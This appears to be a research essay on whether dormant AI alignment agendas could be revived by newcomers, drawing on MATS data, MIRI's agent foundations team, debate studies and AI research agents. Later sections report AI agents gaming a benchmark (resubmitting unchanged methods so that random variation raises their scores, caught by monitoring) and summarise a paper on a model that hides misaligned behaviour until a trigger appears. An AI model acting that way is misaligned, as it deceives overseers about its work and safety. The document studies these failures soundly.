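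MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* examines ratings of 76 to 106 fellows in each of four cohorts. In every cohort, a single overall score accounts for between 60% and 69% of the variation in the four ratings. Because the four contribute about equally to that score, one can work out r, the average correlation between any two of them:

share of variation ≈ (1 + 3r) / 4

A share of 60% gives an r of about 0.47, and 69% gives 0.59. So a fellow whose mentor rated her highly for domain skill usually got good marks for everything else. The analysis calls this a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every rating. But people who are good at one part of research may also be good at the others, and these figures can't distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, the ratings don't help much in telling technical skill from judgment. They also don't show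 improvement, because the analysis has no matching ratings from before the program.

MATS also reports that grades for fellows' written research plans agreed only weakly with mentors' opinions of the fellows, and that the agreement was weaker in later cohorts. A plan sets out what a fellow intends to investigate and why, so it should reflect some of the fellow's judgment. The graders and mentors may have valued different things, or one set of marks may have been mostly noise.

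A 2025 MATS survey doesn't make clear what alumni gained from the program. Their most common answer, given 32 times, was better research or technical skill, which the survey grouped together. Stronger résumés, professional connections and references from mentors came up 75 times combined, and these could help someone's career even if she had learned nothing. The survey was also voluntary, and people whose careers had gone well were probably more likely to answer.

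### A test of research taste

For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS tried to measure research taste directly. Many research groups asked applicants to assess a hypothetical research direction in a structured test. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 people who took it. Their scores had almost no correlation (0.03) with a combined score for research, technical and soft skills.

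MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports a correlation of 0.64 between scores on the test's two parts, so the scores were not simply random. The test therefore seems to measure something that the skills score doesn't, as one would expect if taste is separate from technical ability. However, the program had already screened out applicants with low skills scores, which makes any correlation with those scores look weaker than it would be among all applicants.

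It is unclear whether the test measures taste. A randomly chosen applicant whom at least one research group wanted has a higher taste score than one whom no group wanted about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The skills score does about as well, at 62%. Some groups may have looked at the taste scores before choosing, which would make the agreement partly circular. Also, 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools averaged 64.2 on the test, almost the same as the people in its top category, so applicants can apparently do well on it without having the judgment themselves.

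The analysis came out before mentors had rated any of that cohort, so it couldn't show whether high scorers went on to do better research. MATS could now check this. It could also give a second version of the test to the fellows and to the 63 or so people on its waiting list. If the fellows' scores improved more, that would be the first reasonable evidence that a program had taught taste. The people on the waiting list were probably weaker applicants on average, so the comparison should use each person's change in score.

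### Chris Olah's exercises

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who led much of the early work in mechanistic interpretability, published a list of exercises for developing research taste. The first is essentially to ask a more experienced researcher to rate one's ideas.

The exercise works by shortening the wait for feedback. A large experiment might take a month, or about 160 working hours, to show whether one idea was good. A mentor can comment on ten ideas in an hour, so the learner gets roughly 1,600 times as many judgments per hour. The mentor will sometimes be wrong but can still steer the learner away from the ideas most likely to fail.

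Olah has written down a method for teaching research taste, but it requires someone who already has that taste to rate ideas. After an agenda has been dormant for a long time, a log of a few hundred ideas rated by such a person could partly replace them, if newcomers rated each idea themselves before looking at the recorded rating.

She could also practice on papers. She would read only the motivation, write down the experiment she would run, and then see what the researchers did. Next she would read their method and predict the result. She would have an answer within an hour. But if she thought of a better experiment than the published one, it would count as a wrong answer.

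### The shortage of mentors

Newcomers can study ARENA's curriculum on their own, but a mentor can supervise only a few people. Rocket and colleagues call mentor time the limiting constraint on MATS. Of the mentors they surveyed, 95% said that another scholar would have slowed their own projects. In winter 2024–25, when money was also short, MATS added fewer mentors than it had hoped and accepted only 77 scholars.

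The shortage has since eased. MATS had a little over 20 mentors in winter 2023–24 and about 100 in summer 2026, for around 120 fellows. But MATS could recruit those mentors from a growing field with many working researchers, and a dormant agenda would not have such a pool.

Rebuilding could be slow. Suppose five experienced people are left, and each takes on three newcomers a year. One newcomer in three stays, and needs three years to become a mentor. There would be five mentors until the third year, when there would be ten, and there would be 20 after five years. More money might persuade more newcomers to stay, but it would not shorten the three years by much. If nobody were left at the start, the first generation would have to teach itself.

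Mentors can save some time by using a curriculum for the early teaching. In winter 2023–24, Nanda put 30 people through a month of remote training that ended in a short research project, then took on ten. This also let him see their work before committing to them. Written applications are a poor substitute for seeing someone's work. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* finds that applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a standard coding test helped applicants get in but had no relation to those ratings, which may be partly because nearly everyone admitted could already program well. Someone restarting an agenda probably can't pick out the people with good judgment from their résumés.

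### How far written material could take a newcomer

Interpretability still looks like the easiest agenda to enter this way. Nanda considers it unusually easy to learn alone because there are many tutorials and experiments need little computing power. He recommends spending at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on projects of one to five days each. A good programmer could be running small experiments of her own within about two months. She would have more trouble choosing a larger project. Nanda often sees newcomers working on lines of research that the field has lost interest in, because they can't learn this from the old papers. Tutorials also go out of date, and ARENA says techniques in AI safety can become obsolete within months.

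A good engineer could probably learn enough about post-training from written material to train a small model on preferences. ARENA's May participants rated their ability to implement RLHF, given a working version of PPO, at 4.6 before the course and 8.5 after. Huang and colleagues' reproduction of OpenAI's work is stronger evidence, because they had to get real results. Neither shows whether a newcomer could learn to judge a large model's behavior.

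Debate was not one of ARENA's main topics in 2026, and participants asked for material on it and on scalable oversight in general. A newcomer would have to work from the published studies and their appendices. She could rerun a debate between two models in an afternoon and see at once whether it worked, but a study with human judges takes months. She would get few chances to learn from her mistakes, and would probably make several that an experienced team would have warned her about.

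Agent foundations is the hardest agenda to classify. Any trained mathematician can follow the theorems, but Kwa's team needed months to grasp the problem framing even with a mentor. One place where newcomers still learn that framing is Dovetail, a small research group. Its *Contributors* page listed five people in May 2025, including two undergraduates and a physicist who became interested in agent foundations after joining the AI Safety Camp program in January 2024. The group's leader, Alex Altair, had been a MIRI fellow and a MATS scholar. So people without a background in agent foundations still join the field, but these newcomers had someone from the previous generation to ask.

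## What happened when alignment agendas stopped and restarted

Dovetail's newcomers could ask someone who had already worked in their field. Cases where people restarted an agenda with nobody to ask would be more informative, but clean examples are hard to find because when an employer closes an alignment team, somebody usually continues the work elsewhere.

Past interruptions might still help settle whether conceptual agendas, such as agent foundations, are easier to revive than experimental ones, such as debate.

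### The case for theory and the case for experiments

Theorists need time and papers but hardly any equipment, and a proof stays valid when a company withdraws a model. Demski, for example, has offered to supervise a project that uses logical induction, which dates from 2016. According to MATS's *Abram Demski* page, one logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, a second represents AI progress, and the question is when one should trust the other. Nobody had to repair the original theorem first. But a newcomer who doesn't know how the original researchers framed the problem might spend years extending old theorems in directions those researchers would have thought pointless.

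Experimenters leave more to work from, including protocols, code, data and a result to compare with. If a newcomer's judges score far below the published figure, she knows something is wrong. But the models she needs go out of use, as did the 2023 version of GPT-4 used in the NYU debates.

That may be a smaller obstacle than it seems, because reviving an agenda means producing new results rather than repeating old ones. She could run the old protocol on a current model, and might prefer to. But she would lose a way to check her own technique, since a different result could come from the new model or from her mistake.

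Restarting an agenda is a fair test of revival only if everyone had stopped working on it and the people who restarted it had not learned it from the people who left. Otherwise, the restart shows only that people can resume work they already know how to do.

### The end of MIRI's agent foundations team

MIRI changed its priorities some months before it closed its agent foundations team. In its April newsletter, MIRI (2024) said it had made a major shift toward public communication and policy because it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve the alignment problem in time. It was still supporting technical research then. MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), published on June 14, announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month to work independently.

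Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but they now doubted that this type of research could produce significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders considered changing the team's focus or making it an independent group, with its own restricted funding and MIRI still as its legal sponsor. They decided against both, though they praised the team's work.

MIRI closed the team because of a forecast about time, not because it had found the theorems wrong, so anyone with a different forecast had a reason to continue. One commenter on the announcement had drafted an open letter against the closure, arguing that the research should be ready for a period when AI could help with it. After talking to the team, the commenter decided that it would be healthier for them to work independently, but reported that the members had not yet agreed on a leader or an agenda.

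The closure took time away from research before it happened. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that the decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, followed by grant applications and a job search. By August 8 he had been out of work for a little over a month and had no funding. He set up a page where readers could pay him directly. Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly the same work, and he expected to do so. For a few weeks, whether the agenda continued in public depended heavily on what a few people without salaries chose to do next.

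### What the former members published

The first new result came about five months after the team left. In December, *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) proposed a new way to represent cause and effect. Eisenstat was also one of the six co-authors.

Scientists often draw causes as a graph, with arrows between variables, and use the graph to read off which variables are independent. This goes wrong when one variable is an exact function of others. Let X be the energies of all the particles in a gas, Y their average, and Z a thermometer reading equal to Y plus a random error. Then:

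- If someone knows Y, then X tells her nothing more about Z.
- If she knows X, then Y tells her nothing more about Z, because she can calculate Y herself.
- X and Y together do tell her something about Z.

No graph can represent all three facts, because under the rules for reading graphs the first two would make Z unrelated to both X and Y. The new method instead treats each possible outcome as a point in a box whose sides are independent sources of chance. A variable's history is the set of sides it depends on. Before anything is observed, two variables are independent under every allowed set of probabilities exactly when their histories share no side. This also holds for quantities calculated from the original variables, such as averages.

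Five months therefore doesn't measure how long a revival takes. Factored space models reframe finite factored sets, which Garrabrant had developed at MIRI, and he and Eisenstat still gave MIRI as their affiliation. The paper is better evidence that the ideas had spread, because it lists Magdalena Wache and Matthias Mayer as equal contributors with Garrabrant and credits others with writing it up.

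Demski kept working on what he calls tiling agents, the question of when an agent that can modify itself would preserve its desirable properties. In August 2024 he gave two motivations for this research: learning when AI systems would want to keep their safety properties, and when people could justifiably trust AI systems. *Seeking Collaborators*, his call for people to join him, listed four, and one of the new ones was learning whether an AI would choose to interfere with human decisions. He was still developing this framing while the team had no institution.

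He described the next stage in *Understanding trust project update*, a note from January 2026. He had published two conference papers. The first treated self-modification as a special kind of action whose effects the agent knows for certain. In the second, which he considered an incremental improvement, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its reasoning.

Eisenstat's main result of 2025 was a theory of concepts called condensation. In *Condensation*, Demski explains it by describing an information desk whose clerks fetch notebooks to answer questions. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer, and the aim is to fetch as little text as possible. Suppose fluid mechanics and population dynamics each need ten pages of their own and the same five pages on differential equations. If both notebooks include the equations, the clerk fetches 30 pages for a visitor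 who asks about both subjects. If the equations have their own notebook, tagged for both subjects, the clerk fetches 25. Good organization therefore separates out shared ideas. Eisenstat proved that any two people who organize the same data well enough will arrive at nearly equivalent concepts and could translate between them.

The former colleagues also stayed in touch, and Demski's follow-up, *Condensation and relevance*, came out of conversations with Eisenstat. Agent foundations had lost an employer, but on the definition used here it was never dormant between 2024 and 2026.

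### Teaching without an institution

Demski also trained newcomers during this period. He reported in *Understanding trust overview presentations* that he had been working with four students through AI Safety Camp since mid-January 2025, and that most of them planned to keep meeting every Thursday after the program ended. Two became co-authors of his first trust paper, which he had drafted before the project began. The meetings were still going a year later, and anyone interested could ask to join.

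Demski's departure from MIRI may even have made some of the agenda's knowledge public. He said he left feeling somewhat burned out on highly secretive work, which he thought slowed research down because it got less feedback, though he said some people at MIRI disagreed. He planned to write more in public and to open some of his research calls to visitors.

He also recorded most of the student meetings so that strangers could learn the agenda from them. The only obstacle to releasing the recordings was that he dislikes listening to himself talk, which made it hard for him to edit them or check other people's edits. By January 2026 he had uploaded two, with more to follow. A dozen hours of a researcher explaining his thinking to beginners might preserve more of how he frames the problem than another paper would.

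### The team at Resolution

By early September 2026, Demski, Garrabrant and Eisenstat were colleagues again, having joined Gillen and Hänni on the new team at Resolution. Resolution is a nonprofit founded by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. It launched as Sequent and has since announced a $160 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving. The base grant is $108 million, and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution hopes to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

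The new team formed about 26 months later, but it had very little to relearn, since at least four of its five members had worked for MIRI or learned from Soares. Gillen names three current projects. The first two, on concepts and on trust, continue work Eisenstat and Demski had been doing on their own. The third looks for better foundations for game theory. One motive for joining was to find out whether AI could speed up their research.

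The reunion is therefore almost no evidence of whether strangers could revive agent foundations from its papers. It does show that a few theorists can keep an agenda going cheaply. They managed with grants, donations and video calls, and Demski doesn't mention having to replace a laboratory, license or server.

It is uncertain whether the agenda will now spread beyond its veterans. Resolution as a whole doesn't currently plan to recruit people who need substantial mentoring, and its founders acknowledge that this could reduce opportunities for newcomers. Gillen's team intends to recruit experienced researchers first, and interns and junior researchers later.

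### Debate moves between organizations

Debate has never had a closure as definite as MIRI's. Its experiments with people stopped at one institution and started again at another.

| Date | Work | Connection with earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Irving, Christiano and Amodei propose debate at OpenAI | None |
| 2019 | Barnes, Christiano and others run experiments with people at OpenAI | Christiano took part in both |
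| 2022 | Parrish and colleagues publish two human studies at NYU | No authors from the OpenAI experiments |
| 2023 | Michael and colleagues publish a third NYU study | Two of Parrish's co-authors. Irving and Barnes commented on the draft |
| 2024 | Khan and colleagues use models as debaters | Khan had commented on the 2023 draft |
| 2025 | Brown-Cohen, Irving and a colleague propose prover-estimator debate | Irving again |
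| 2026 | Carro and colleagues test 507 people | No authors from the 2023 study |

The longest gap between human studies of debate runs from 2019 to 2022, but work continued during it. Barnes and Christiano were still writing about obfuscated arguments at the end of 2020, and Parrish's team must have begun work well before it published. There were at most some months in which nobody was running debates with human judges. Irving, a co-inventor of debate, also continued, moving from OpenAI to Google DeepMind and then to the UK AI Security Institute. He now leads Resolution, a nonprofit that also employs much of the agent foundations field.

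The 2022 studies are the closest thing in this history to a restart by new people. OpenAI's rules were public, yet neither study found a significant benefit from debate. Differences in design could explain that result just as well as a failure to pass on tacit skills.

NYU's positive result a year later was not a restart by strangers, because the team included veterans of the 2022 studies.

The study by Carro and colleagues is stronger evidence that new people can do this work, despite some doubtful statistics. But Carro's team joined an agenda that was still active, and by 2026 they could read several detailed papers and write to any of the earlier researchers.

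### Ought and factored cognition

Ought, a small nonprofit, studied factored cognition, an idea closely related to debate. Its researchers hoped that people could solve a hard problem by dividing it into small pieces, each of which someone could handle without seeing the rest. If that worked, a supervisor might check a powerful AI's work piece by piece.

Ought first tested this with human participants. In an experiment it reported in January 2020, participants judged arguments about movie reviews, but each saw only one step of an argument and never the review. They caught some of the false claims by finding an implausible step, but they often disagreed about which steps were valid, even though no argument had more than five. Ought called the method brittle.

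Ought then turned to building Elicit, a research assistant that runs on language models, and in 2023 Elicit became a separate company. Ought had carried the main idea of its earlier agenda into this work. In 2022 it published a tutorial and open-source software for splitting a question into parts and giving each part to a language model. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun led the nonprofit and then the company.

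Ought's history suggests that one skill within an agenda can fall out of use while the others stay in use. Programmers who divide tasks among language models now practice decomposition constantly, but that work doesn't teach them to write instructions that get 20 strangers to judge an argument the same way. Someone repeating the human experiments would have Ought's reports, but might have to rediscover much of how to run the experiments.

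Ought's change of direction also complicates the argument that experiments age badly, because it shows that an advance in AI can make an agenda's methods obsolete while making the agenda easier to revive. Better models mean that a program can now call one thousands of times for less than it costs to hire one participant for a day. That made the version with human participants look old-fashioned, but it also made the underlying idea much easier to test.

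### Impact measures, a possible dormant agenda

A better test would be an agenda that its founders left and nobody picked up. Impact measures nearly fit that description. These penalties discourage an AI agent from disturbing its surroundings more than its task requires, for example by smashing a vase on its way across a room. Researchers proposed several between about 2018 and 2020.

One of the best known, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, penalizes an action for changing how well the agent could pursue other goals:

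penalty = average of |value after the action − value after doing nothing|

The penalty is the average change in how well the agent could achieve a set of other goals. Suppose there are two such goals, and the agent could achieve values of 0.8 and 0.5 on them if it did nothing. If smashing the vase lowers the first value to 0.6 and leaves the second unchanged, the penalty is (0.2 + 0) / 2, or 0.1. The designer multiplies this by a chosen weight and subtracts the result from the agent's reward.

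The formula is short, and the early experiments used small simulated worlds that run on an ordinary computer. The designer still has to choose the other goals, the weight, and what "doing nothing" means in a world that changes by itself. The researchers argued over these choices in public, so a newcomer would have their arguments as well as the code.

Turner has since moved on to other subjects, and the agenda is much less active than it was. It may not have stopped entirely, because a few people in reinforcement learning could be using similar penalties under another name. Somebody would have to search that literature to find out. No clear revival seems to have happened either, so impact measures provide no figure for how long one would take.

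Impact measures would be a good subject for a deliberate test, though. A few able students could try to produce one new result from the public record, without contacting Turner or his co-authors, who would then judge whether the result was worth having.

### Losing scientists and losing laboratories

None of these histories separates the loss of people from the loss of materials. The economist Fabian Waldinger found a way to do so in German and Austrian universities. *Invest in brains, not buildings, to raise scientific output and impact* (Waldinger, 2012) points out that this is usually difficult because the best scientists prefer productive universities and also make them more productive, while good universities attract more money for laboratories. Comparing universities with good and bad staff or facilities would therefore mix up cause and effect.

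Waldinger used two shocks unrelated to how well a department was doing. In 1933 the Nazi government began to dismiss Jewish scientists and political opponents, and about 15% of scientists lost their posts. During World War II, Allied bombs destroyed some universities' buildings and left others intact. For each shock, he compared the departments it hit with those it didn't, before and after.

| Loss of 10% of | Short-run fall in output, in standard deviations | Later |
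|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 0.21 | Output still lower almost 50 years later |
| Buildings | 0.05 | Recovery by 1961 |

A standard deviation measures how widely departments' output normally varies, so these are moderate effects. Losing scientists did about four times as much damage as losing the same share of buildings, and the damage lasted far longer. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) adds that dismissing a star scientist did much more harm, because stars are key to attracting other successful scientists.

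The results fit the idea that people's knowledge is harder to replace than equipment, but they don't show that tacit knowledge was the reason. Waldinger attributes the effect of star scientists to recruitment. A department that lost Max Born would have had trouble hiring good physicists even if he had left complete notes.

The analogy with alignment has other weaknesses. The universities kept operating throughout, so this evidence doesn't show what happens when research stops and later restarts. Many of the dismissed scientists continued their research abroad, so their knowledge left their departments but remained in physics. OpenAI's loss of the Superalignment team resembles this more than the disappearance of an agenda would. The figures also can't predict what happens when everyone leaves, because the damage may not grow in proportion to the loss. Multiplying 0.21 by ten to get 2.1 standard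 deviations for a complete loss assumes that it does.

Waldinger warns that science now relies much more on expensive equipment, such as particle accelerators. His warning applies most to post-training, where outsiders lack both people and computing power, and hardly at all to agent foundations.

### Which kind is easier to revive?

| Agenda | What stopped | First new work afterwards | Did the original people return? | Dormant? |
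|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | MIRI's team, June 2024 | December 2024 | Yes, and they had never stopped | No |
| Debate | OpenAI's human experiments, around 2020 | 2022 | Not as authors in 2022, but two advised the 2023 study | Probably not |
| Factored cognition | Ought's human experiments, after 2020 | 2022, with language models | Yes | No, except perhaps the human experiments |
| Impact measures | Much of the work, after about 2020 | No clear revival | No | Uncertain |

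None of the four cases is a revival from documents, so they can't settle whether theory or experimental work is easier to revive. They do weaken the popular argument that theory is easier because it is cheap. Agent foundations recovered quickly because its researchers were still available, and the low cost of theory helped them stay so. If they had all taken other jobs in 2024, cheap equipment would have been little help to a successor who didn't know which problems mattered.

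Debate gives slightly more reason to hope that newcomers can revive an agenda without help from the people who worked on it before. New groups have twice run human experiments on debate without an author from the preceding group, and the second got a positive result. Experimenters also find out sooner than conceptual researchers when they have gone wrong. So a conceptual agenda seems likely to take fewer resources to keep going but to be harder to revive once everyone has left. The evidence that it is harder to revive is thin, and one good counterexample would overturn that claim.

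Eisenstat's theory could supply one. *Elementary condensation* describes how a reader came across his forty-page mathematical paper and tried to find out why it had drawn attention. People evidently can learn new agent foundations work from the text, at least while its author and his colleagues are around to discuss it. But following a proof is easier than extending the theory. It would be much stronger evidence if a reader like this one proved a further theorem without speaking to Eisenstat or Demski, and they then agreed that it was a theorem they had wanted.

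## Using language models to record and revive research knowledge

The reader who worked through Eisenstat's paper could still have written to him with questions. Someone who revives an agenda after everyone has left won't be able to ask the original researchers, but might have a language model that can draw on everything they published. Such models could help record what experts know before they leave, get old code and experiments running again, and supply judgment that the written record lacks. They are already fairly good at restoring code, but it is much less clear that they can supply judgment.

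### Recording what experts know

Experts leave out what seems obvious to them, and an interviewer from outside the field may not know what to ask. A language model given a project's code and messages could generate more specific questions, such as why one run used a different setting from all the others.

Interviewing experts in pairs may help. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 model-written research proposals. Each researcher worked alone, then discussed disagreements with a partner. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of researchers outside the pair 53% of the time. Afterwards it matched 68% of the time, counting only judgments in which the researcher felt strongly confident.

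The team recorded the discussions and used a model to sort the reasons for disagreement. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23%, the two researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalize. Scores alone would not have distinguished a misreading from a real difference in judgment.

Models can also check written records for gaps. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents did alignment research and documented it. Before each training run, the agent wrote a short paper explaining its method and motivation, which it could not change after seeing the result. Another model compared the paper with the code and rejected the paper if it left out anything a reader would need to repeat the run. A similar check on OpenAI's summarization work might have caught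 the square root that was in the code but missing from the printed formula, though it could not have recovered a reason that appeared in neither the code nor the paper.

These agents relied heavily on written records because each attempt began with no memory of earlier ones. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where five agents shared results, the agents achieved 17.1% of the possible improvement on one problem instead of 23.3%. Removing a survey of earlier research lowered the figure from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each comparison used single runs, so the differences could be partly luck. The agents that wrote and read the notes were also copies of the same model, so a person might learn less from the same notes.

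Researchers who work with coding agents write instruction files for them with commands, conventions and warnings. Resolution expects to write many such instructions as it automates its research. These files could be useful to a successor, since people notice quickly when an agent follows a wrong instruction. But *Automating AI safety*, a guide to preparing software documentation for coding agents, warns that condensing it too much may destroy useful information.

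Writing a rule down doesn't ensure that an agent will follow it well. In trial runs for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues noticed that agents committed to an idea too early, so they told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing a paper, unless a reviewing agent judged the exploration sufficient. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The rule described what a careful researcher does without explaining how she knows she has explored enough.

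### Restoring code and experiments

*PaperBench* (2025), by Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, tested whether AI agents could reproduce 20 machine learning papers by writing their own code, without seeing the original code. The papers' authors helped write the grading criteria. The best agent scored 21% on average.

Kirgis and colleagues report that agents now reproduce published research far better than they could two years ago. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the top score on MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions, had reached 64% by February 2026, up from 17% about 16 months earlier. Results outside machine learning are weaker. No agent tested on PRBench reproduced a physics paper from start to finish, and agents on NatureBench matched the published results for only a minority of tasks from Nature and its sister journals. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*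 cautions that nearly all these tests used models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so current models could score considerably higher.

Researchers have also begun to study the details that papers leave out. *RECLAIM* (2026), a study of whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, cites work on recovering tacit knowledge for automated reproduction.

The most encouraging evidence that agents could restore old software is how they handled unexpected faults in the main experiments by Kirgis and colleagues. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, the agent found the cause and fixed it. The agents overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in the software that ran them. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in errors. Rebuilding the environment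 for an old library such as Lucid is similar work, so an agent could probably do much of it.

Old code can still run but give different numbers, for example after a move to version 3 of TransformerLens. A successor therefore needs the original outputs for comparison, but telling an agent to match them could encourage cheating. In the study by Chen and colleagues, monitoring caught 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods. In 26 of those cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score. Hiding the original outputs from the agent and requiring several runs would be safer.

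Agents could also make the contact-free reproduction test less expensive. Few alignment results would attract 29 attempts from people, but an assessor could afford that many with agents, since model use cost Chen and colleagues about $4 per agent per hour. However, copies of one model are likely to misunderstand the same sentence in the same way, so the assessor should try several different models and count 29 copies of one model as far fewer than 29 independent attempts.

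### Can agents supply research judgment?

Two 2026 studies seem to give opposite answers, although both mainly used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the structure and controllability of the personas that language models adopt. The other asked for a way to detect when the data given to a type of model that works on tables has changed in character. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, rented processors and web access, but could not look up the answers because the original papers were not public. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

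The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' early ideas, but the agents tested them on small or artificial data sets, dropped them when the results were poor, and wrote up weak negative findings. The researchers gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A second attempt at the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same faults.

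Chen and colleagues instead gave agents ten known alignment failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to find a training method that would reduce it in a small open model. Three to five benchmarks measured each failure, and the score on each was the share of the possible improvement:

share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

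If a model's score rose from 0.6 to 0.8, the method achieved half of the possible improvement. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. With three benchmarks, a method that achieved 50% on two and nothing on the third would have an average of 33% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not ignore a difficult benchmark. The researchers also disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general ability.

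For each of the ten failures, the best-scoring method also reduced that failure on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The failures became less frequent but did not disappear.

| | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer an open research question | Reduce a known failure in a small model |
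| Definition of success | A paper good enough for a leading conference | Higher scores on chosen benchmarks |
| Feedback during the work | Written reviews from AI models | A score after each attempt |
| Final judges | Authors of the original papers | Hidden benchmarks and automated audits |
| Result | Two rejections | Improvement on all ten failures |

### Did checkable success make the difference?

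It probably explains much of the difference. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did get feedback, much of it right. They ran their own reviewing agents, which never accepted the papers and raised many of the flaws that the researchers also found. But these reviews listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. Someone has to interpret a written review, while a score shows directly whether a change helped. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives clear feedback as the main reason to expect AI to speed up capabilities research before safety research.

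The studies also differed in other ways. Chen's agents could submit roughly 150 methods for a failure and keep the best, and they only had to improve on an untrained model. NeurIPS reviewers might have rejected the agents' work too, for example because 98% of their methods for reducing flattery used one approach that built on earlier research.

The question about changed data could also have been scored numerically, since a detector either notices a change or misses it. But the agent had to choose its own tests, which were mostly artificial, and after several failures it argued that no such detector could exist. Perhaps Chen's agents benefited most from good measures that somebody else had already chosen. Kirgis and colleagues could test this by giving an agent the original authors' data and a scoring program. If the agent still failed, being able to check success would be a weaker explanation.

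Chen and colleagues put a lot of human judgment into their benchmarks. When they let agents train against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. A successor who inherited a good set of benchmarks could therefore inherit some of its designers' judgment in a form an agent can use. Such benchmarks would be most useful in post-training and little help in agent foundations, where most of the problem is choosing what to measure or define.

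The Chen study's comparisons between agents and people need caution. The team asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, allowing up to eight hours for each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and on three failures no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. The team also started 30 runs from human ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which agents chose their own direction. So agents may not need an expert's initial idea once experts have built the benchmarks, but this doesn't show that they can do without experts.

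An agent might be able to recover some of what a company's post-training team knows, at least for failures that an automated audit can measure. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of Anthropic's alignment training. The model trained on the winning data set, which had only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, while the released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. An outsider would still need an early version of a strong model to start from.

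Both studies are small, and neither is neutral. Kirgis and colleagues covered only two papers, and their graders knew that an AI had written the results. Some of the core team are also known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near. Two of the three researchers on the other study were affiliated with Anthropic, which makes the model they tested.

### Predicting what researchers would do next

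A model might lack the judgment to run a whole project but still suggest good next steps. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this on four alignment papers from 2026. The researchers removed everything except each paper's main finding and asked seven models to guess the missing experiments, with up to 64 proposals each time. Another model judged whether a proposal matched a hidden experiment. With all seven models' proposals combined, except for two results excluded because of suspected memorization, the recovery was:

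| Paper | Hidden experiments recovered |
|---|---|
| Model Spec Midtraining | 8 of 8 |
| Prefill Awareness | 10 of 12 |
| Alignment Pretraining | 7 of 9 |
| Conditional Misalignment | 2 of 7 |

The last paper shows that a model trained on a mixture of harmless recipes and poisonous fish recipes can seem safe until someone mentions fish or the sea. The models proposed two natural follow-ups: changing the proportion of poisonous recipes, and trying to remove the problem with more safety training. The other five experiments connected the finding to inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for bad behavior during training so that the model will not show it otherwise, but no model made this connection. Even after the researchers revealed one of the five, the models never proposed the two least obvious ones.

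This connection may come from knowing what else a field is worried about. But the researchers counted a good proposal as a failure if it was not in the paper, and the models did propose some reasonable alternatives. One commenter found errors in the check for memorization, which had flagged a model as having memorized a paper published after the model's release. The commenter doubted that any model had memorized the papers, but worried that the samples were small and that the prompts might not have brought out the models' full ability. The researchers conceded that the check was poor.

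The *TASTE* benchmark tests how well models judge proposals, using 92 pairs for which a researcher had a clear and confident preference. Other researchers agreed with that preference about 77% of the time, and the best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The other leading models were close to chance. Because the sample is so small, the margin of error on Fable 5's score is at least ten percentage points, so even its result is barely distinguishable from chance.

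Examples of past judgments helped some of the models but not others. The models' explanations suggest that they often relied on shortcuts, such as judging by which techniques a researcher tended to like. A log of an expert's ratings could therefore teach a model what she prefers but not why. People might learn more from such a log, but nobody seems to have tested that either.

Models do better on questions with measurable answers, as in the Chen study. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two research ideas would score higher on benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, the model was right 64% of the time, compared with 49% for human experts.

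### Theory as a filter for errors

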